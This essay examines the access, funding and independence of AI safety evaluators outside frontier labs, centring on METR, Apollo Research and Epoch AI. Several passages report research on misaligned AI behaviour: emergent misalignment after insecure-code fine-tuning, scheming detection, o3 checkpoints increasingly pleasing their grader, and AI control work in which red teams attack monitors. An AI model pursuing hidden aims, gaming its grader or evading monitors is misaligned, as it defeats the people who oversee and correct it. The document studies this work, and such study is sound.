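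The lead author, Miles Brundage, expected in 2024 to lose only a modest amount of information by leaving OpenAI. He and his co-authors later wrote that public information rarely contains enough detail for meaningful assurances about how a system behaves. These views are compatible, because persuading a legislator that AI is advancing quickly takes far less information than certifying that a particular model is safe.

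Time has been short as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the actual figures:

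| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK government's AI institute | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

Charnock and colleagues explain that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tests, but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A lab may also keep changing the model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI reported that its own testers had confirmed a fix to GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK institute could not verify the final configuration.

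In the autumn of 2026, labs began to let a few outsiders work inside. METR carried out a "high-access assessment" at Anthropic, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. One of the four, Transluce, planned to spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), which outsiders cannot judge from a published score.

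### Computing power, pay and legal protection

Even if labs opened all their files, outside researchers would still be short of computing power and money. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and universities have nothing comparable. But few safety experiments involve training such a model from scratch. Retraining a small open model costs far less, and labs sometimes give researchers free use of their models, though this makes the researchers dependent on the labs. The lack of computing power matters most for questions about large-scale reinforcement learning, the stage in which a lab rewards a model for completing tasks, because some behaviours may emerge only when that training is very long and varied.

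Joining a lab doesn't always solve the access problem. Some lab employees told Transformer that they had little more access to frontier models than academics do. A fair comparison is therefore between outside research and the job a researcher would actually get at a lab, which may come with much less than the lab's full resources.

The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to the same article. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat because it sets students against mostly experienced staff. But a large difference in pay still affects who can afford to work outside the labs and makes experienced engineers especially hard to recruit.

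Legal protection would be much easier to provide. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) points out that labs' terms of service forbid much of what a safety tester has to try, such as getting round a model's safeguards. A tester who finds a serious flaw could lose their account or face a lawsuit. The paper asks labs to promise not to sue people who test in good faith or suspend their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) adds proposals from software security, which has established ways for researchers to report flaws. It calls for a standard report form, a disclosure programme at each lab, and a shared channel for flaws that affect several companies' models.

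Brundage and colleagues also recommended such protections, but only for testers who follow established good practice. They added this condition because a promise covering anyone who claims to be a researcher could also shield attackers from liability. A lab would need to set the conditions carefully, but it could grant this protection without revealing any trade secrets.

Outsiders may also not know which problems matter in practice. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than a third party could learn. It also argues that detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't want, takes different expertise, which an outside team can build and apply at several labs. A developer may know why one of its runs went wrong but not whether its competitors have had the same problem.

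### Irving's "bad take"

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), accepting the job in December 2023. He thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy, because most of the research he would have wanted to do seemed to fit better at a company with frontier models and enormous computing power. About two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he called this "a bad take" and blamed it, uncharitably, on his "AI lab blinders". His explanation goes roughly like this:

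1. Some research is easiest inside a lab, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete white-box access to the best models.
2. Lab researchers sensibly specialise in this work, and it is then easy for them to regard it as the important work overall.
3. Shared tastes and some groupthink narrow their choices further, so the labs' safety efforts end up covering a small part of the available strategies.

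The work that most needs doing may not be the work a lab does best. Irving thought it far from clear that the labs' few strategies would be enough, and thought outside organisations might come up with the ones that work.

Suppose there are ten strategies for making advanced AI safe, each with an independent 10% chance of success, and the labs pursue three. The chance that at least one of the three works is 27%. If outsiders pursue the other seven, the chance of at least one success rises to 65%. But if the labs' three strategies have a 30% chance each and the other seven only 2%, the labs alone have a 66% chance of at least one success, and the outsiders raise it only to 70%. So Irving's conclusion depends on the neglected strategies being reasonably promising, and his post doesn't argue for any particular one. He does say that no single bet in alignment, the field he is turning to, is very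 likely to work, which makes variety more valuable.

Irving was leaving AISI to start a nonprofit for alignment research when he wrote this, so he had a reason to want it to be true. His experience may also be unrepresentative, because a government institute gets deeper access than most outsiders do. And outsiders don't automatically choose different strategies from the labs. Transformer reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers for a surge of work on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's internal workings). Still, Irving once accepted the access argument and gave it up after working outside the labs, so his opinion is better evidence than the same opinion from someone who had never worked in one.

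### What outsiders have found

A surprising safety result from 2025 needed no private access. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no disturbing answers to them. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, which suggests that the apparent bad intent mattered more than the code.

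Working outside OpenAI, Betley and colleagues discovered the effect using the retraining service that the company sold to the public. They also found it in open models. OpenAI could have withdrawn the service, which Charnock and colleagues would class as grey-box access. Other researchers soon reproduced the effect in open models small enough to study cheaply, and traced it to patterns in the models' internal activity. Only OpenAI's researchers could look for such patterns inside GPT-4o itself.

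AISI's work on AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm even if it has bad aims, shows that outsiders can sometimes start research before a lab has anything to inspect. According to *Reflections on AISI*, no developer had such defences in place when the institute began, so its researchers had one team simulate them and another attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this general kind, though *Reflections on AISI* doesn't claim that the institute's research caused this.

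In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used public models to study abilities that could speed up AI research, and found that these were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They could determine what the models were able to do, but not how much faster any lab's research had become. To find that out, METR needed Anthropic's private data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

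Joint work with labs falls between inside and outside research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier studies with OpenAI, including one that Højmark and colleagues published in July 2026 on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please whatever grades it. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader would reward. An outsider with only the finished model could have seen that it favoured the grader, but not that the tendency had grown during training. However, the lab has to agree to a joint study, so nobody learns about the studies it would refuse.

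### Which research needs the inside

Outside researchers need a lab's access mainly for questions whose answers would differ from one lab to another. Retraining on insecure code can corrupt language models from several developers, so outsiders could study the effect with whatever models were available. But experiments on other models can't show whether OpenAI's monitors cover every internal use of its models. Nor can they show whether a lab's latest training run rewarded deception, or whether its staff ignored a warning.

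Judgements about whether a model is safe to release depend heavily on such facts. These judgements also most need an impartial assessor, so the work with the strongest case for being done outside labs is often the hardest to do there. Outsiders can develop many new techniques on open models, though.

Some general questions still require a lab's access, because an effect may appear only in the largest models or the longest training runs. A method for detecting deception might work on a small open model and fail on a frontier one. Outsiders can develop the method, but someone with access has to check that it works on frontier models.

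Theoretical work, much policy research and tests of products already on sale need no inside access. Outsiders are better placed than lab staff to compare rival companies, because those companies won't readily show each other their models. Outsiders can also keep their test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train a model to pass without fixing the underlying fault. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that access arrangements should protect this secrecy.

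## How independent are researchers who work outside the labs?

The argument for leaving a lab requires only that outside researchers have smaller conflicts of interest than lab employees, not that they have none. Some conflicts continue after a researcher leaves, and the next employer brings others. How much independence the researcher gains depends a lot on what happens to their shares in the lab and on who funds the new job.

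### Shares, friendships and the way back

A researcher who leaves a lab but keeps the shares loses as much as any employee when the price falls. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, but in February 2026 Anthropic offered current and former employees a chance to sell up to $6 billion worth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell. A former employee who turns down such an offer chooses to keep a financial interest in the company.

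An evaluation organization can keep staff who own shares in a lab away from the work where those shares matter most. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from Apollo's evaluation of that company. Under this rule, a former Anthropic researcher with Anthropic shares could still evaluate OpenAI, and a damaging report on OpenAI might make those shares more valuable. The researcher would also have a stake in general questions, such as whether governments should limit the training of larger models. Selling the shares removes all of these conflicts.

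Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Ties to Anthropic are especially close because many of its staff come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and did much to build the field of AI safety. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of AI safety work, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic himself.

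An outside evaluator with friends at a lab may hear sooner that a test was badly designed. But it is unpleasant to publish a harsh judgement of a friend's work, and no rule can forbid friendship in a field as small as AI safety. An organisation can at least give each review to the people with the fewest ties to the lab, and ask someone from another field to read the draft.

Outside researchers may also hope to work at a lab later, which Moore and colleagues counted as a threat to independence among auditors. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top labs. This makes it easier to stay at METR, but base salary doesn't include equity, which has made many lab employees rich. In accounting, American law bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. AI evaluators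 could similarly make staff wait a year before joining a lab they have assessed, though this would deter some of the people they most need to recruit.

Other restraints affect people whether or not they want to return to a lab. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticisms of labs beyond a few trusted people. In her experience, the main causes were confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power. Evaluators usually have to sign a new confidentiality agreement to see anything private, in addition to any they signed at an old job. Informal power can also affect people who have never worked at a lab, since a lab can decline to invite them in.

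### How METR handles money

METR has stricter rules about lab money than most organisations in the field. Donations provide most of its funding, it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and it says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing any that remain in the assessments they affect. METR itself decides what mitigation is possible, but disclosing conflicts in the assessment is quite useful because readers don't have to search for them elsewhere.

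METR has tightened its rule on donations. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It added that it had generally been stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. By the autumn METR stated on its website that it could not accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because many wealthy donors give shares to a charitable fund, which then owns them, but still choose who benefits by later recommending where the fund should send the money.

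The rule doesn't mention former employees or investors. METR lists support from Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, and through recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt took part in it. This conflict is less direct than a payment from Anthropic would be, and an investor doesn't necessarily want lenient evaluations. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, an unlikely position for someone trying to protect an investment in an AI company.

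METR's most direct material benefit from the labs is free tokens, the fragments of text by which labs measure and charge for the use of their models. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR (2026) said it took no fee from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free credits during the investigation. METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, so losing them would affect more than its evaluations.

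The credits are a much weaker incentive than a fee of the same size, since METR can't turn them into bonuses or savings. Donors could also replace much of this support. In July 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, $600,000 for computing. But even if METR paid full price for every token, it would still need a lab's permission to test an unreleased model, so its dependence on labs for access matters more than its dependence on them for credits.

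METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the need for good relations with companies affected some of its judgement calls, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A reader choosing between labs would have wanted those comparisons. But METR also called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR's dependence on companies for access therefore seems to have softened its presentation in places without preventing a serious criticism. It is hard to say more, because outsiders can't see any criticisms METR decided not to make.

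Some facts about METR's own position may be private too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation, and applies them to funding and relationships with labs as well as to technical secrets. There are ordinary reasons for this, such as donors who want privacy or ongoing negotiations, but it means readers must rely partly on METR to decide which of its conflicts they should know about.

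### Donors who own part of a lab

There seems to be no published figure for the share of all AI safety funding that comes from lab employees or investors, but something close can be worked out for one organisation. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations to the organisation of $70,000 or more, and those with stated amounts total about $50 million between June 2022 and October 2026. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) gave 96% of this, and Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another 2.5%.

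Coefficient's biggest funder is Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. Facebook's parent, Meta, now builds frontier models, and Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. So nearly all of the large donations to Epoch came through two people with past or present investments in AI developers. This doesn't show that either of them influenced Epoch's work. Coefficient has its own staff and some other donors, and the 96% excludes Epoch's contract income. But if Coefficient stopped funding it, Epoch would find it very hard to replace the money.

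Lab employees could soon become much larger donors. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimated in March that these pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion at the company's valuation of $380 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient had ever given. Much of this money may go to global health or politics, and the co-founders may not keep their pledges in full. But 1% of the estimated total would be $378 million, more than seven times all the donations in the Epoch calculation.

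Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year and gets $4 million of it from Anthropic employees, who give in proportion to the value of their shares. If the share price halves, the nonprofit loses $2 million, a fifth of its budget. Its staff therefore have some reason to hope that Anthropic does well, even if none of them has ever worked at a lab or owned shares in one.

According to Transformer, the version of Anthropic's policy announced in February 2026 requires independent reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR's ban on such donations addresses this conflict. Transformer found that three other safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy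 on donations from frontier lab employees. Without one, readers can't tell whether these nonprofits turn such donations down.

Donors can also shape a field by choosing whom to fund. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". An organisation that didn't get a grant isn't a reliable source on why, and Coefficient could think the campaign is a bad idea. Either way, people who own shares in labs will probably be less willing to fund groups that ask labs to stop than groups that help labs manage risk. This is the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues described in social media research.

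(The reporting on this subject has the same difficulty. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in the article. Transformer's publisher has also received money from Longview Philanthropy, which supports METR.)

Labs also fund policy advocacy. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which educates the public about AI and promotes safeguards, bringing the total to $40 million. Anthropic said that the group could not spend either gift on influencing elections. Although the gifts don't fund research, they complicate Brundage's hope for more policy voices independent of industry, because even a group that wants stricter rules for AI may depend on a company those rules would cover.

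### Working for the lab under contract

Apollo Research does almost the opposite of METR. It generally charges labs a market price for evaluations, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay and that established industries work this way. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules stop a lab from buying a particular answer, but Apollo still wants to be hired again, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Apollo presents paid contracts as suitable until the field matures and other arrangements look promising, so it may not disagree much with this criticism.

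Epoch AI also takes contracts from labs, and one contract led to the best-known dispute about an outside researcher's independence. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December and reported a score of about 25%, while earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch revised its paper around the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Most people learned of that support in January 2025, when critics drew attention to it online.

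Epoch then explained what the contract involved:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch was finishing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.
- OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the material, but the promise was only verbal.
- The contract had stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that a lab was paying, but not all of them, and had not said which lab.

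Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's involvement. Some of them might have refused to write problems for OpenAI if they had known. Readers also saw OpenAI's impressive score on an apparently independent test without knowing that OpenAI had paid for it and held most of the answers.

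None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may also have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. The secrecy was still harmful because it left people who suspected cheating with no good way to settle the question.

Epoch AI promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access from the start. It now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and it lists its clients by name. Before taking a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. It still works for OpenAI, and the 2026 list includes an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a newer set of problems that mathematicians have not yet solved.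 Using unsolved problems partly addresses the concern about access, since there are no solutions for a company to see in advance. Schmidt Sciences also helped fund the pilot for that set, so a lab was not its only backer.

### Biases that don't come from the labs

A researcher with no connection to any lab could still be biased. The most obvious pressure comes from funders and colleagues who already believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. A researcher who concluded that the danger was small would be telling most potential funders that their grants had been poorly spent. METR's mission includes giving the world early warnings, which may make it too ready to find reasons to issue one.

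This bias probably points in a different direction from the ones described above. Ties to Anthropic might make an evaluator too kind to Anthropic, while the movement's beliefs might make them too pessimistic about AI in general. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different questions. An evaluator could overstate the danger of the whole industry and still overrate how well Anthropic handles it compared with other companies.

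Alarming results also get more attention than reassuring ones. Suppose 20 teams independently test a harmless model for some dangerous behaviour, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one team reports the behaviour is 64%. If journalists cover that result and ignore the rest, the public will hear that the model is dangerous, even if no team did anything wrong. Researchers can reduce this problem by announcing their tests in advance and publishing the results whatever they are. METR's record is fairly good here. It has publicly agreed with several of Anthropic's low risk ratings, though disagreeing would have drawn more attention.

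Researchers outside the labs can also have a financial interest in AI. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This makes sense as insurance, since a nonprofit that studies AI will have more to do if AI advances quickly. But Epoch also benefits financially from an AI boom while publishing data that investors read. Epoch discloses this conflict, which is small because any one publication must have only a tiny effect on its portfolio.

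### "Nobody is independent"

Outside researchers have conflicts of interest too, but leaving a lab can make a researcher's conflicts much smaller. A lab employee may depend on the company for a salary, shares worth millions, promotion and daily approval. A METR evaluator who has sold any lab shares may depend on the same company for access and tokens, and may know some people who work there. The employee has much more to lose by displeasing the lab.

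The three organisations also differ from each other in what they accept.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from labs | None | Market rate, never tied to the result | Yes, for benchmarks, evaluations and reports |
| Other support | Free tokens, but no donations from frontier lab employees | No grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Donations, nearly all of the large ones from Coefficient |
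| Main safeguard | Discloses remaining conflicts in each assessment | Excludes staff with a financial interest in the company | Discloses sponsorship and data access |

METR's funding rules look like the strongest of the three, but they work only while donors will pay for evaluations that labs could easily afford. If every evaluator copied METR, they would all compete for a few donors and could end up sharing those donors' biases. Two evaluators paid in different ways are more useful to a reader than two paid by the same foundation, because their agreement is less likely to come from a shared bias.

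The Gujarat experiment suggests another way to pay evaluators, in which a regulator assigns them to labs and the labs only contribute to the pool that pays them. Evaluators would then depend less on the labs' goodwill and the donors' opinions, though a government that wants a national AI industry could introduce its own bias. The pool would not give evaluators the right to inspect anything inside the labs, and as long as labs control that access, evaluators will still have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

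## Can outsiders be given inside access and stay independent?

A lab that gives outside researchers inside access can still control what the public learns from them. Depending on the agreement, the lab may be able to veto their report, remove non-public information from it, or withdraw before they finish. METR has worked under many agreements since its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude. The terms have improved a lot overall, though not steadily.

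### Who could veto, redact or withdraw

Under the confidentiality agreements for its early tests, METR was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the lab what it found, so the lab could have kept an alarming result to itself. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had never meant to claim that this was meaningful oversight. Its priority was to develop testing methods that governments, labs or other organisations could use later.

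In August 2025 METR published a detailed evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, but OpenAI's staff had to approve the text first. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had taken out: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that these cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, which is probably true, though readers couldn't check this themselves. Sato also thought this kind of review was reasonable for a report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

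METR then tried to assess whole companies instead of single models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to examine each company periodically and combine the results into a public report on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first attempt, the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. It worked like this:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information.
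2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not for approval.

No company could block the public report. But any of them could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its information, so a company that disliked its private report could have kept itself out of the public one without readers knowing it had taken part. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and the public report omitted some interesting supporting details without notice.

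METR admitted that it offered the silent exit partly because it needed good relations with the companies, and that it had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to the main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary scientific caution, but it becomes a bias if an evaluator demands stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, and outsiders can't tell whether METR did.

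Two later reviews of Anthropic gave the company more control than it had over the *Frontier Risk Report*. In September 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review and redact any part of it. They had begun the work before Anthropic announced better terms in October, and expected different terms in future. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But an unused veto can still affect a report, because writers may soften passages they expect the lab to block.

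| METR's work | Could the lab block it? | What could the lab remove? | Could the lab withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | METR had no right to publish | Anything | Yes, these were informal pilots |
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | Yes | Passages it would not approve | Yes, the work was voluntary |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | No | Non-public facts about itself | Yes, silently, until it approved the use of its information |
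| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | It could edit the text, but METR had to sign off | Anything, with METR's agreement | Yes, the work was voluntary |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Yes | Anything | Yes, the work was voluntary |
| Assessment inside Anthropic, November 2026 | No | Non-public information | Yes, and Anthropic dropped one planned check |

METR staff have also spent time inside Anthropic and OpenAI testing the systems that monitor the labs' own AI agents.

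### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment at Anthropic went much deeper than its earlier reviews. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, one of the things Benton wanted outsiders to be able to see when he joined METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and put in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees had company equipment and workspace, and their access was similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

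The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It also saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures for staffing and for the computing power used in different parts of training, employee surveys, data on how staff used AI, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented", but Lorica notes that it did not include unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. So the team relied heavily on data Anthropic had collected about itself. After an earlier review of Anthropic, METR had warned that its own methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did, but a team relying on the company's data would find it hard to detect.

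METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR called the uncertainty high and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

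The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The best models are also approaching the top score on many of the benchmarks. The confidence interval covers only statistical error within one method of analysis, so the wider range probably deserves more attention.

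METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, if progress is now twice as fast, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and progress without its help would be about 1.2 times the old pace. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI accounts for 0.24 of the extra 0.3. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

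During the assessment, a member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That is roughly what a careful organisation should do, but the case also confirms that AI evaluators hoping to work for the company they are reviewing is a practical problem.

The other was Anthropic's decision, midway through, to drop a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion that Anthropic could have been reacting to. But outsiders had good reason to want the check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track, and describes plans for outside evaluators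 to monitor such figures.

### What a reader can check

Anthropic could not veto METR's findings. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic could require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information, but that Anthropic decides what falls within them. METR described the redaction right more broadly, as covering any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

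METR used that right to report that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

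| METR's conclusion | What a reader can use to judge it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast as before | Published scores, including some for internal models that outsiders can't test |
| AI causes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up | METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted the reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration over the next year | METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |

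Readers can only partly check even the top row of the table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Readers can see those scores in METR's report, but they can't run the benchmarks themselves.

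Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. In November she called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, while noting that the team's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up were redacted. Even a METR employee who specialises in this subject therefore has to take a central conclusion on trust, as does anyone else who has not seen the unredacted version.

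Even the secret evidence may not settle the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. A second opinion helps most when evidence is this ambiguous, because another expert might interpret the same numbers differently. The ambiguity also means that a small bias towards a company could change the conclusion without anyone noticing.

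Readers cannot tell from the public report whether Anthropic removed only trade secrets or also some embarrassing facts. METR saw everything that Anthropic removed, and said it had described every redaction that was important for its conclusions. But it also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives METR a reason not to object, which may make its silence on a particular redaction less reassuring.

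The main conclusion was not especially damaging to Anthropic either. Dario Amodei had already argued in September that the industry should slow down, partly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Investors may also like to hear that a company's research is speeding up. METR's accompanying review, which found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own warning threshold, was less welcome. But neither document tested what would happen if METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise or that its safeguards had failed. The dropped check on computing power could have produced such a finding.

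### The comparison with bank supervisors

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He wrote that Anthropic would do this whether or not its rivals did.

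Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) sets out criteria for evaluators, including independence and expertise in testing frontier models, which covers understanding how tests can go wrong. To be independent, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment from labs, and it meets the equity rule if its staff hold no Anthropic shares. Its operational independence is less clear because it relies on labs for access and free tokens.

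Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic makes up a small part of Accenture's business, so the partnership may not count as financial dependence. But Accenture's position resembles that of an audit firm that also earns consulting fees connected with its client, an arrangement Moore and colleagues saw as a threat to impartiality.

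An evaluator can have access and independence but still lack the necessary skill. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a TechCrunch event that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are examining, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She also said that repeating a test may require the model's weights. So another team could struggle to confirm METR's results even if Anthropic published all of them.

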